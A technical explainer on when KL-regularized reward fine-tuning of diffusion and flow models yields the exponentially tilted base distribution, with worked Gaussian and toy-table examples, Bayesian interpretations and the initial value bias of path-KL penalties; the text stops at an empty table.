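# When reward fine-tuning of diffusion models amounts to conditioning the pretrained model

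## Diffusion samplers, rewards and the tilted distribution

Diffusion models and flow models are generative models, which produce new images, video clips, protein structures or other objects that resemble their training examples. They start from random noise and turn it into a finished sample over many small steps. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, describe them as the main tool for learning complicated high-dimensional distributions, and language as a growing application.

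A pretrained model of this kind reproduces the spread of its training data, mediocre pictures included. Developers usually want something narrower, such as images that match the prompt or that people like. Reward fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights so that its samples score higher under a numerical reward function, in most cases with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Call the original the base model, and write p for the distribution of its finished samples and r(x) for the reward of a sample x. On paper, the best compromise between reward and penalty has a simple form:

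p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λr(x)).

This tilted distribution, or tilt, is the base distribution with every sample reweighted by its exponentiated reward. The reward scale λ sets how strong the reweighting is. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which is why some researchers describe fine-tuning as conditioning the pretrained model. Whether real training arrives at p* depends on how the samplers work.

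### From noise to a sample

An image is a long list of numbers, so it is a point x in a high-dimensional space. There are many acceptable pictures of a dog and no single best one. Some are more typical than others, and a probability distribution over pictures describes how typical each one is. Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, therefore define generation as drawing a random point from the data distribution.

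Let time t run from 0 to 1, with X_0 pure Gaussian noise and X_1 the finished sample. In between lie mixtures of the two. The simplest recipe is

X_t = tX_1 + (1−t)X_0,

which is almost all static at t = 0.1 and a slightly grainy picture at t = 0.9. Write p_t for the distribution of such mixtures over all training images and all draws of noise. Then p_0 is the standard Gaussian and p_1 is the data distribution. Assume that pretraining succeeded, so that p_1 is also the base distribution p.

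The sampler moves points from p_0 to p_1 using a velocity field v(x,t), which assigns a direction and a speed to every point x at every time t. It draws X_0 from the Gaussian and repeats the update X_{t+h} = X_t + h·v(X_t,t) with a small step h until t reaches 1. As h shrinks, these updates approach the solution of the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dX_t/dt = v(X_t,t).

For one known pair of image and noise, the mixture moves in a straight line with velocity X_1 − X_0. Many pairs pass through the same noisy point x, but the field can have only one value there. The right value is the average velocity over those pairs, v(x,t) = E[X_1 − X_0 | X_t = x]. A training method called flow matching learns this average by regression. It mixes noise into an image and trains a neural network to predict X_1 − X_0 from the mixture under squared error, which the conditional average minimizes. Holderrieth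 and Erives prove that the resulting ODE turns Gaussian noise into the data distribution, and that its samples have distribution p_t at each time t. They name Stable Diffusion 3 among the image generators trained this way.

Diffusion models grew out of a different quantity, the score ∇log p_t(x). It is the gradient of the log density of noisy images, and it points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. Lecture notes by Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derive the identity that makes the score learnable. For the mixture above it reads

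∇log p_t(x) = (t·E[X_1 | X_t = x] − x) / (1−t)².

The only unknown on the right is the average clean image given the noisy one, so a denoising network provides both the score and the velocity. The two are related by ∇log p_t(x) = (t·v(x,t) − x)/(1−t). With Gaussian starting noise, "diffusion" and "flow" models differ mostly in parameterization.

### Sampling with and without injected noise

The ODE is deterministic once X_0 is fixed. The same trained network can also drive a stochastic differential equation (SDE), in which the sampler adds fresh noise as it goes:

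dX_t = [v(X_t,t) + (σ_t²/2)∇log p_t(X_t)] dt + σ_t dW_t.

Here W_t is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. In simulation, the last term adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t√h at each step of size h. The user can choose any noise level σ_t after training, and σ_t = 0 gives back the ODE. X_t has distribution p_t at every time t for every choice of σ_t.

*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) gives a compact proof. Under the ODE, the density obeys the continuity equation ∂_t p_t = −div(p_t v), which expresses conservation of probability mass. Injected noise spreads the mass out and adds the term (σ_t²/2)Δp_t, where Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives. The added score term in the drift pulls mass back toward dense regions and contributes −div(p_t·(σ_t²/2)∇log p_t). Because p_t∇log p_t = ∇p_t, this equals −(σ_t²/2)Δp_t. The two contributions cancel, leaving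 the ODE's continuity equation. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced the deterministic counterpart of a diffusion, known as the probability flow ODE.

*Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (2026) points out that the distributions are guaranteed to match only when the ODE is well-posed, meaning roughly that it has a unique solution from each starting point. It also notes that the literature often assumes this without proof. Holderrieth and Erives are not very worried about the assumption, arguing that neural networks have bounded derivatives. They are more concerned that a real network only approximates v and the score, and that a real sampler takes finite steps. Because of these errors, some noise levels give better samples than others, and practitioners find the good ones by trial and error.

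A more important limit for fine-tuning is that the theorem covers each time separately, so the trajectories can differ. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. Under the ODE, the starting noise determines the finished picture. Under the SDE, one starting point can lead to many pictures, and the start matters less as the sampler injects more noise. Lu warns against swapping one kind of sampler for the other without checking which quantity matters. A user who only looks at finished samples will not notice the swap, but an objective that depends on the starting noise or the path can have a different optimum for each sampler.

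### Why reward alone is not enough

For images, the reward function is usually a neural network. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists rewards for agreement with the prompt, aesthetic quality, human preference and physical consistency. A reward can also encode an observation. The slides *Reward fine-tuning for flow and diffusion models* (Domingo-Enrich, 2024) give the example r(x) = log p(o|x), the log-probability of observing o if the sample is x. Nearly all of these rewards apply only to clean images, which are not available until sampling ends.

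Suppose training maximized only the expected reward E_q[r], where q is the distribution of the fine-tuned model's samples. The expected reward cannot exceed the highest reward of any image, and it equals that maximum only when q puts all its probability on images that have it. So if a single image has the highest reward, the optimal model generates that image every time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this can happen in language models even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly and exploration is perfect. The optimum is still a model that generates only one text, because the objective has no term for variety and any probability on the second-best text lowers the expected reward. The paper cites such degeneration, with less fluent and more repetitive output, in tasks from translation to code generation.

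Imperfect rewards add a second problem. Reward networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that score highly for the wrong reasons. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) connects these to the unwanted artifacts that appear when fine-tuning optimizes the reward without accounting for the base model. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still lists mode collapse (the model producing only a few kinds of image) and drift from the base model as common results of aggressive optimization.

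### The KL penalty and its exact optimum

The standard remedy charges the model for leaving the base distribution. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))],

the average, over samples from q, of the log ratio of the two densities. It is infinite if q puts probability where p has none. It is not symmetric: KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ. And it is never negative. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives −KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(p/q)] ≤ log E_q[p/q] ≤ log 1 = 0, and equality requires p and q to be the same distribution.

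The regularized objective is to maximize E_q[r] − (1/λ)KL(q‖p). Multiplying by λ changes nothing about which q is best, so the problem becomes

maximize λE_q[r] − KL(q‖p) over q.

Developers of language models use the same objective when they train on human feedback. Its solution does not need calculus. Write the tilt with its normalizing constant,

p*(x) = p(x) exp(λr(x)) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(λr(x))],

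and assume Z is finite, as it is whenever the reward has an upper bound. Take any q with finite KL(q‖p) and finite expected reward. Substituting the formula for p* into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p*) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x) − λr(x) + log Z] = KL(q‖p) − λE_q[r] + log Z.

Rearranged, this is

λE_q[r] − KL(q‖p) = log Z − KL(q‖p*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, log Z does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero if q = p* and positive otherwise. The tilted distribution p* is therefore the unique optimum among all distributions of finished samples, and the maximum is log Z. Any other q falls short of this maximum by exactly KL(q‖p*), so maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from p*.

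Mattar and Freedman (2026) work out the two extremes in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*. As λ goes to 0, the penalty dominates and the tilted distribution approaches p. As λ goes to infinity, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward points within the support of p, so the collapse recurs when the penalty is weak enough.

The argument so far treats q as a free choice, but training a diffusion model adjusts network weights, which set the velocity at each step and thereby determine the distribution of finished samples. Evaluating that distribution's density takes too much computation for a large model, so most methods replace the KL term in the objective with a penalty on the squared difference between the new and old velocities, as Passaro and colleagues explain. With suitable time weighting and a noisy sampler, this penalty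 equals the KL divergence between whole sampling trajectories, which is only an upper bound on the divergence between finished samples. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the straightforward version of this substitution generally has an optimum other than the tilted distribution. The identity therefore gives the target distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that a sampler trained step by step reaches it.

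### A one-dimensional example

A case small enough to solve by hand makes the target concrete. Let the base distribution be N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward be r(x) = −(x−2)², and set λ = 1. The reward is highest at x = 2, where it equals 0. The tilt is

p*(x) ∝ exp(−x²/2 − (x−2)²) ∝ exp(−(3/2)(x − 4/3)²),

which is the Gaussian N(4/3, 1/3). Its mean lies two thirds of the way from the base mean to the reward's peak, and its variance is a third of the base variance.

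Under the base, the expected reward is −(1 + 4) = −5. Under the tilt it is −(1/3 + 4/9), about −0.78, and the KL cost is ½(1/3 + 16/9 − 1 + log 3), about 1.10. The objective is therefore −1.88. A separate calculation of the normalizing constant gives log Z = −4/3 − ½ log 3, again −1.88, as the identity requires. Other choices of q do worse, each by its own divergence from the tilt:

| Distribution q | Expected reward | KL(q‖p) | Objective | KL(q‖p*) |
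|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, N(0, 1) | −5.00 | 0.00 | −5.00 | 3.12 |
| Base moved to the tilt's mean, N(4/3, 1) | −1.44 | 0.89 | −2.33 | 0.45 |
| Tilt, N(4/3, 1/3) | −0.78 | 1.10 | −1.88 | 0.00 |
| Near-collapse on the peak, N(2, 0.01) | −0.01 | 3.81 | −3.82 | 1.93 |

The last row has almost the highest reward possible and a worse objective than a plain shift of the base.

The deterministic sampler in this example can also be written explicitly. With the straight-line mixture, the base velocity is v(x,t) = (2t−1)x/(t² + (1−t)²), and solving the ODE gives X_1 = X_0. The distribution narrows until t = ½ and then widens again, and every sample ends where it started. A deterministic sampler that produces the tilted distribution from the same Gaussian noise has to end at X_1 = 4/3 + X_0/√3, because trajectories of an ODE on a line cannot cross and so the samples must keep the order of their starting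 points. This sampler produces the tilted distribution exactly, but it lowers the reward of some individual samples. A start at 0 ends at 1.33, with a much better reward than before, while a start at 2, which the base sampler leaves at the peak of the reward, ends at 2.49, and its reward falls from 0 to −0.24.

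## What the tilt keeps of the pretrained model, and when it is a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-regularized reward maximization is Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so the tilt is a Bayesian update rather than only resembling one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer. If that is right, an ideally fine-tuned model is the base model plus some information, and it should behave like the base model wherever that information is irrelevant.

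### Fine-tuning as inference

The argument starts from a binary "optimality variable" O, where O = 1 means roughly that a sample is as good as it should be. Korbak and colleagues tie O to the reward by setting P(O=1|x) = exp(λr(x)). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward must never be positive. Any reward with an upper bound can meet this condition after subtracting a constant, which cancels in the tilt anyway. Now draw x from the base model and then draw O. Bayes' rule gives

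P(x|O=1) = p(x) exp(λr(x)) / P(O=1) = p*(x),

and the normalizing constant Z is the probability that a random base sample has O = 1.

Nobody can compute this posterior directly for images, so an approximation q has to stand in for it. Variational inference is the standard way to find one: it picks the q that maximizes a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Jensen's inequality supplies the bound,

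log P(O=1) = log E_q[exp(λr(x)) p(x)/q(x)] ≥ λE_q[r] − KL(q‖p).

The right side is the fine-tuning objective. By the identity in the previous section, the two sides differ by KL(q‖p*). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that this is mathematically the usual proof behind variational inference, and that the result was already in the literature on control as inference.

The Bayesian reading explains the role of the KL penalty, which is to bring in the prior. It also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, which distinguishes a bad target from a good target badly approximated. Korbak and colleagues support this reading with two cases. Reward maximization without a divergence penalty degenerates, while generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution without being reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-regularized training.

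This is a good argument for treating p* as the target, but it does not show that exp(λr) is evidence of anything. The derivation defines O in terms of the reward, so learning that O = 1 adds nothing to what the reward function already contained. The update deserves to be called Bayesian only if λr(x) is the log-likelihood of something that exists apart from the training objective.

### A label and a score

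The tilt is a Bayesian update when the reward is a classifier's log-probability and λ = 1. Let P(y|x) be the probability that picture x has label y, and let r(x) = log P(y|x). The tilt is then p(x)P(y|x)/Z, which is the distribution of base samples given the label. Zhao, Uehara and colleagues (2024) use this fact for fine-tuning in *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They train a classifier on labelled examples, use its log-probability as the reward, and prove that the model at the KL-regularized optimum samples from the conditional distribution given the label. Their proof is for a noisy sampler that starts every trajectory at the same point.

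Suppose a base model can produce only four pictures, and the label is "dog".

| Picture | Base | Probability of "dog" | Tilt, λ = 1 | Tilt, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.357 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.238 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.9 | 0.237 | 0.386 |

You can produce the λ = 1 column without training by drawing pictures from the base model, labelling each one at random with the classifier's probabilities, and keeping those labelled "dog". The share kept is Z = 0.38. The λ = 2 column squares the likelihood, which is correct if two independent annotators both answered "dog" but gives the label too much weight if only one did. Zhao and colleagues allow any positive exponent, which they call the strength of the guidance, but their target is the ordinary conditional distribution only when the strength is 1.

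Now replace the classifier with an aesthetic score out of ten.

| Picture | Base | Score | Tilt, λ = 0.1 | Tilt, λ = 1 | Tilt, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 5 | 0.372 | 0.160 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.300 | 6 | 0.308 | 0.326 | 0.119 |
| C | 0.200 | 6 | 0.206 | 0.218 | 0.079 |
| D | 0.100 | 7 | 0.114 | 0.296 | 0.794 |

The scores give no reason to prefer one of these columns over the others. If the scorer switched to marks out of a hundred, the same λ would be ten times as strong. The designer has to choose λ, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far offers little help with such choices.

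Statisticians call updates of this sort generalized Bayes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, update a prior using a loss function instead of a likelihood, and recover ordinary Bayes when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, applies generalized Bayes to reward training and calls the exponentiated reward a pseudo-likelihood.

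In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) consider rules that assign a reward function r_y(x) to every possible observation y and tilt by it. They show that such a rule agrees with Bayesian conditioning for every y if and only if λr_y(x) equals log P(y|x) plus a term that depends only on y. Otherwise they call the result a decision posterior, which is a randomized choice that trades performance against departure from a default, not a belief about an unknown fact. The strength of the update is then part of the decision problem and is not fixed by any probability model.

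The theorem doesn't contradict Korbak and colleagues, because it requires agreement over all observations. For a single bounded reward, we can always define an event O with the right probabilities, but defining a whole consistent set of observations is much harder.

McAlinn and Takanashi also give a reason to use the KL divergence. If a problem splits into independent parts whose losses add, the solution should split the same way. Among f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio, only KL has this property, up to a constant factor. For example, if a picture's foreground and background are independent under the base model and the reward is the sum of a foreground term and a background term, they remain independent after tilting.

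### Conditioning inside one fixed model

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, approaches the question from the other end. He assumes that the KL-regularized optimum is exactly a conditional distribution inside one joint model, fixed in advance, and works out what the rewards must then look like. Write c for the context, such as a prompt, and y for the signal that triggers the update. Let r_y include any value attached to later consequences, which Ortega writes as a separate term. The assumption forces

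λr_y(x,c) − log Z(c,y) = log [P(x|c,y) / P(x|c)].

The right side is the pointwise mutual information between x and y given c, which is the log of the factor by which the signal changes the probability of x. It is symmetric in x and y. In the dog example, learning the label raises the probability of picture D from 0.1 to 0.237, and learning that the picture is D raises the probability of the label from 0.38 to 0.9, a factor of 2.37 in both cases. Ortega derives a coherence condition from this symmetry, which is that a designer cannot choose the rewards for updating pictures on labels independently of the rewards for updating labels on pictures.

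With a fixed joint model, the law of total probability also requires the posteriors to average to the base distribution, weighted by how often each signal arrives. Picture A has probability 0.105 after "dog", which arrives 38% of the time, and 0.581 after "not dog", which arrives 62% of the time. The weighted average is 0.400, its base probability. A designer who always tilts toward higher aesthetic scores never makes the compensating update toward lower ones, so the average moves. Reward fine-tuning is meant to raise the expected score, but conditioning on whichever signal arrives cannot raise it on average.

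Ortega's identification result concerns the reverse inference, from the update to the reward. Comparing the tilted model with the base reveals reward differences between two outputs in the same context, provided λ is known:

λ[r(x) − r(x')] = log [p*(x)/p(x)] − log [p*(x')/p(x')].

For pictures D and A at λ = 1 in the second table, this gives 1.08 + 0.92 = 2, the true difference in score. The comparison cannot reveal the absolute scores, since scores of 95, 96, 96 and 97 would have produced the same table. Any term that depends only on the context and the signal also drops out. An observer with full access to both models could therefore rank the pictures for one prompt without knowing whether any of them was good.

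Ortega presents exact identification as a strong extra assumption, not a general property of KL-regularized updates. Most rewards in image generation don't satisfy it, so for them "conditioning" is an analogy. Much of what makes the analogy attractive still follows from the algebra of the tilt, without requiring a likelihood.

### What an exact tilt preserves

For a finite reward, the weight exp(λr(x))/Z is positive and finite at every x. A set of pictures to which the base gives zero probability therefore still has zero probability after tilting, and a set with positive probability keeps some. A bounded reward gives numbers as well. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, then Z lies between exp(λr_min) and exp(λr_max), so for any set S of positive base probability

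e^(−λR) ≤ p*(S)/p(S) ≤ e^(λR).

With λR = 5, a kind of picture that the base model produces once in a million draws can become at most 148 times as common. The exact tilt only changes the probabilities of outputs the pretrained model can already produce.

The weight depends on x only through the reward. Dividing the formula for p*(x) by the formula for p*(x') removes Z and leaves

p*(x)/p*(x') = [p(x)/p(x')] · exp(λ[r(x) − r(x')]).

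Pictures with equal reward keep their relative probabilities. B and C, for example, keep their ratio of 3 to 2 in every column of both tables. The tilt changes how often each reward level occurs but not the distribution of pictures within a level. If a feature f is independent of the reward under the base model, its frequency stays exactly the same, because E_p[f·exp(λr)]/Z then equals E_p[f].

This invariance also preserves unwanted biases in the base model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) emphasizes this for tasks where every correct answer earns the same reward. If one correct answer is much more likely than the others under the base model, it is also much more likely under the tilted distribution, and weakening the KL penalty doesn't change their relative probabilities.

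The tilt is also the smallest change that buys its level of reward. Let q be any distribution with finite KL divergence from the base and the same expected reward as p*. Write the identity from the previous section once for q and once for p*, and subtract. The reward terms and log Z cancel, leaving

KL(q‖p) − KL(p*‖p) = KL(q‖p*) ≥ 0,

with equality only when q = p*. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, prove the version in which q only has to reach a target reward or exceed it. They also show that the expected reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current tilt. So unless the reward is constant, each attainable target above the base's own average corresponds to exactly one λ.

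Deleting picture A from the second table and renormalizing raises the mean score from 5.70 to 6.17, with a KL divergence of 0.51. A tilt with λ = 1.07 reaches the same mean with a KL divergence of only 0.25, by keeping A at a probability of about 15% and moving more weight to D.

Minimum change may also explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by the Bayesian view. In language-model training, the expected reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the base. If rewards under the base are Gaussian with standard deviation s, tilting raises the mean by λs² at a KL of λ²s²/2, so the gain is s√(2KL). Training would produce the observed curve if it passed close to a series of tilts with growing λ, though other paths could produce the same shape.

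### Frequencies and diversity

The tilt does not preserve absolute frequencies. A picture gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds (1/λ)log Z, and this threshold rises with λ. In the second table, the threshold is 5.92 at λ = 1 and 6.31 at λ = 3. Picture B has a reward of 6, so its probability rises from 0.300 to 0.326 at λ = 1 but falls from 0.300 to 0.119 at λ = 3.

The tilt can also change the average of features that the reward function doesn't measure. The derivative of the tilted average of any feature f with respect to λ is the covariance of f and r under the current tilt. If highly scored pictures contain more sunsets, sunsets become more common, and a designer can't see why from the reward formula alone.

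Almost any distribution can be written as a tilt of the pretrained distribution p, and this is the most general limit on what tilting preserves. If q has the same support as p, the reward r(x) = (1/λ)log[q(x)/p(x)] makes q the exact optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward to move a base model with two Gaussian clusters to any chosen mixture of them. A tilt preserves probability ratios only between outputs with equal reward, so we learn little from knowing that a model is an exact tilt of its base unless we also know the reward.

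The collapse sets in quickly at large λ because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They mention that a KL weight of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. At that weight, λ = 1000, so a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof shows that the optimum gives every output nonzero probability if the base does. Both results are correct, but an output with nonzero probability can still be rare. At λ = 3, picture A has a probability of 0.8%, so a user who draws ten pictures will probably not see it.

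GX-Chen and colleagues respond by raising the reward of good but rare outputs until r(x) − r(x') = (1/λ)log[p(x')/p(x)], the condition under which the tilt gives x and x' equal probability. The result has more variety than the ordinary tilt because they deliberately give up the base model's probability ratios.

### Cutoffs and soft reweighting

In everyday statistics, conditioning often applies a hard cutoff. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Conditioning discards every text that contains a curse and keeps the others in their original proportions. The equivalent reward is 0 for acceptable samples and minus infinity for the rest, so the support shrinks.

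Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out how the soft tilt approaches this cutoff when the reward is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. Let A be the base model's share of valid outputs. The tilt's share is

μ = A·e^λ / (1 − A + A·e^λ),

and solving for the strength gives λ = log[μ/(1−μ)] + log[(1−A)/A]. To get 90% valid outputs, a designer needs λ of about 4.4 if the base manages 10%, about 2.2 if it manages 50%, and 0 if it is already at 90%. Dymetman concludes that the target share is the more meaningful thing to specify. As λ grows, the tilt converges to the base conditioned on validity, and its KL divergence from the base approaches −log A. For a base at 10% that limit is 2.30, while the tilt with 90% validity costs 1.76.

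At finite λ, some invalid outputs always remain. The soft tilt can still be read as a Bayesian update that conditions on approval by an unreliable inspector. If the inspector approves valid outputs e^λ times as often as invalid ones, the approved samples follow the tilt exactly. At λ = 2.2, that ratio is about nine to one.

With graded rewards, tilting and conditioning give different distributions. Conditioning the four pictures on a score of at least 6 gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which keeps their proportions under the base model. Raising λ never produces this result, because it keeps moving probability from B and C to D. A designer who wants any picture that is good enough, in the base model's proportions, should reward passing the threshold rather than the score itself.

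Dymetman also gives a small example showing that a model can come close to the optimal objective value without sharing the exact optimum's invariants. Five outputs have base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are valid, so conditioning on validity gives them probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate model keeps these proportions among the valid outputs, but 7% of its samples are invalid. Another produces only 2% invalid samples but puts 88% of its probability on the third output. Once λ exceeds about 16, the second candidate has the better regularized objective, even though it is far from the conditional distribution.

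### One tilt for each prompt

Text-to-image models produce a different distribution p(x|c) for every prompt c, and training normally optimizes the regularized objective averaged over prompts. Since the model can respond to each prompt separately, the optimum is

p*(x|c) = p(x|c) exp(λr(x,c)) / Z(c),

with a separate normalizing constant for each prompt, as Fan writes it. Users choose the prompts, so training cannot shift probability from hard prompts to easy ones. Adding a bonus to every picture for one prompt changes nothing, which is Ortega's unidentified baseline again.

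The invariants therefore hold within a prompt but can fail across prompts. Suppose the pictures for "dog" score 6 or 7 with equal base probability, and those for "bicycle" score 5 or 6 with equal base probability. At λ = 1, the probability of the picture that scores 6 falls from 50% to 27% for "dog" and rises from 50% to 73% for "bicycle". The second picture becomes 2.7 times as probable as the first, although they have the same reward and base probability.

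A single λ also changes the model more on some prompts than on others, depending on how widely the rewards vary. Gourabathina and colleagues instead fix the target reward and let λ vary. For each prompt, their guidance method estimates the smallest λ that reaches the target, which is zero where the base model already meets it. This changes the model as little as possible on each prompt while meeting that prompt's target. But for a given average reward across all prompts, a single λ gives the lowest average KL divergence, because the subtraction argument above works prompt by prompt only if λ is the same for all of them.

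## Why a KL penalty on the sampling path can miss the tilt

The tilt is optimal when the penalty is endpoint KL, the divergence between two distributions of finished samples. Most methods instead penalize whole sampling trajectories, which can move the optimum away from the tilt because of the starting noise. Some starting points lead to higher expected reward than others, and matching the tilt exactly would require drawing those points more often, but ordinary training keeps drawing starting points from the same Gaussian.

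### From finished samples to whole trajectories

Take the noisy sampler from the first section and write b(x,t) for its full drift, which combines the velocity and the score term. Fine-tuning changes the network and therefore the drift. In the notation of stochastic control, the theory of steering random processes, the tuned sampler is

dX_t = [b(X_t,t) + σ_t u(X_t,t)] dt + σ_t dW_t,

where the function u is the control. Setting u = 0 gives back the base sampler.

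Consider one simulated step of size h from a state x. The base sampler and the tuned sampler both draw the next state from a Gaussian with variance σ_t²h, and the two means differ by hσ_t u. The KL divergence between Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is h‖u‖²/2. KL divergences add up over successive steps, so for small h the total is

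KL(Q(path|x_0) ‖ P(path|x_0)) = E_Q[∫_0^1 ½‖u(X_t,t)‖² dt].

P and Q are the distributions of trajectories under the base and tuned models. The left side is the path KL for a given start. Girsanov's theorem makes the equality exact in continuous time, and Tang (2024) gives a rigorous proof with the required technical conditions in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*. The right side is easy to estimate by comparing the two networks' outputs along sampled trajectories. Training then maximizes E_Q[λr(X_1)] minus the path KL.

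The path KL is usually larger than the endpoint KL. If q is the distribution of the tuned model's finished samples, the chain rule for KL divergence gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(q‖p) + E_{x_1∼q}[KL(Q(path|x_1) ‖ P(path|x_1))].

The second term penalizes reaching the same picture by a different route. It does not by itself prevent fine-tuning from reaching the tilt. An optimizer that could choose any distribution over trajectories would make this term zero by drawing x_1 from the tilt and then drawing a base trajectory that ends at x_1. The result is Q(path) = P(path)exp(λr(x_1))/Z. In *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the base trajectories with a given endpoint "bridges" and prove that this unrestricted optimum preserves them.

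However, the starting points of these trajectories do not follow the Gaussian. Write

h_0(x_0) = E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_0 = x_0]

for the expected exponentiated reward of a start under the base model. Its logarithm is the soft value function at time 0. Under the unrestricted optimum, the starts have density ν*(x_0) = p_0(x_0)h_0(x_0)/Z. Training that adjusts only the drift cannot produce this density unless h_0 is constant.

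### The initial value bias

When the starting noise stays Gaussian, training solves a separate problem for each starting point x_0. The identity from the first section applies to each problem, with P(path|x_0) in place of the base distribution. The optimal trajectories from x_0 therefore have distribution P(path|x_0)exp(λr(x_1))/h_0(x_0). Here h_t(x) is the expected value of exp(λr(X_1)) under the pretrained model given X_t = x, so h_0(x_0) is the normalizing constant. A sampler produces these trajectories by adding σ_t²∇log h_t(x) to the pretrained drift.

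Multiplying by the density of the start and ignoring the intermediate states gives the joint distribution of the start and the finished sample:

q*(x_0,x_1) = p(x_0,x_1) exp(λr(x_1)) / h_0(x_0).

Averaging over the starts that lead to x_1 then gives the distribution of finished samples,

q*(x_1) = p(x_1) exp(λr(x_1)) · E[1/h_0(X_0) | X_1 = x_1].

The first two factors are the tilt, up to a constant, and the last is the initial value bias. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derive the bias this way and argue that it affects earlier fine-tuning methods that use a KL penalty.

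The starting noise plays the same role here as the prompt did in the previous section, since training cannot move probability from hard starts to easy ones. But users choose the prompt, while the starting noise is an internal detail of the sampler.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely starts, A and B. Start A leads to picture G with probability 0.9 and to a plain picture otherwise. Start B leads to picture H with probability 0.1 and to the same plain picture otherwise. Let exp(λr) be 4 for G and H and 1 for the plain picture. Then h_0(A) = 3.7 and h_0(B) = 1.3.

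| Picture | Base | Tilt | Training with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| H | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The two rewarded pictures together reach 64% instead of 80%. To reach 80%, the sampler would have to use start A 74% of the time. The ratio of G to H also changes, from 9 to 1 under the base model to about 3.2 to 1, although both pictures have the same reward. An exact tilt would have kept the ratio at 9 to 1. So the bias does more than weaken the tilt, and it breaks the main guarantee about what fine-tuning preserves. The guarantee about support still holds, because training only reweights what the base model can produce from each start.

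The extreme case is a sampler with no injected noise. Each start x_0 then determines one picture x_1, so h_0(x_0) = exp(λr(x_1)) and the bias cancels the reward completely. The optimum is the base distribution for every value of λ, so fine-tuning with this objective has no effect, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out. This happens because the base model has only one trajectory from each start, and switching to any other makes the path KL infinite.

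### How much memory costs in the Gaussian example

Most noisy samplers lie between complete dependence on the start and none. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, compute the bias exactly for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward. Along a direction in which the data have variance s², the noise schedule matters only through the number

ψ = exp(−∫_0^1 σ_t²/Σ_t dt), with Σ_t = (1−t)² + t²s².

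This is the squared correlation between the starting noise and the finished sample. It equals 1 for the ODE and falls toward 0 as the sampler injects more noise.

In the running example, the base distribution is N(0,1), the reward is −(x−2)² and λ = 1. From a start x_0, the base sampler produces samples from N(√ψ·x_0, 1−ψ). With ψ = ½ and m = x_0/√2, this distribution is N(m, ½). Tilting it by exp(−(x−2)²) gives N(1 + m/2, ¼). Over all starts, m has mean 0 and variance ½, so the final samples have mean 1 and variance ¼ + ⅛ = 0.375. The correct tilted distribution is N(4/3, 1/3). To produce it, the starts would have to come from about N(0.94, 0.67) instead of N(0,1).

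For general ψ, the mean is 4(1−ψ)/(3−2ψ) and the variance is (1+2(1−ψ)²)/(3−2ψ)².

| ψ | Finished samples | Expected reward | KL from result to tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
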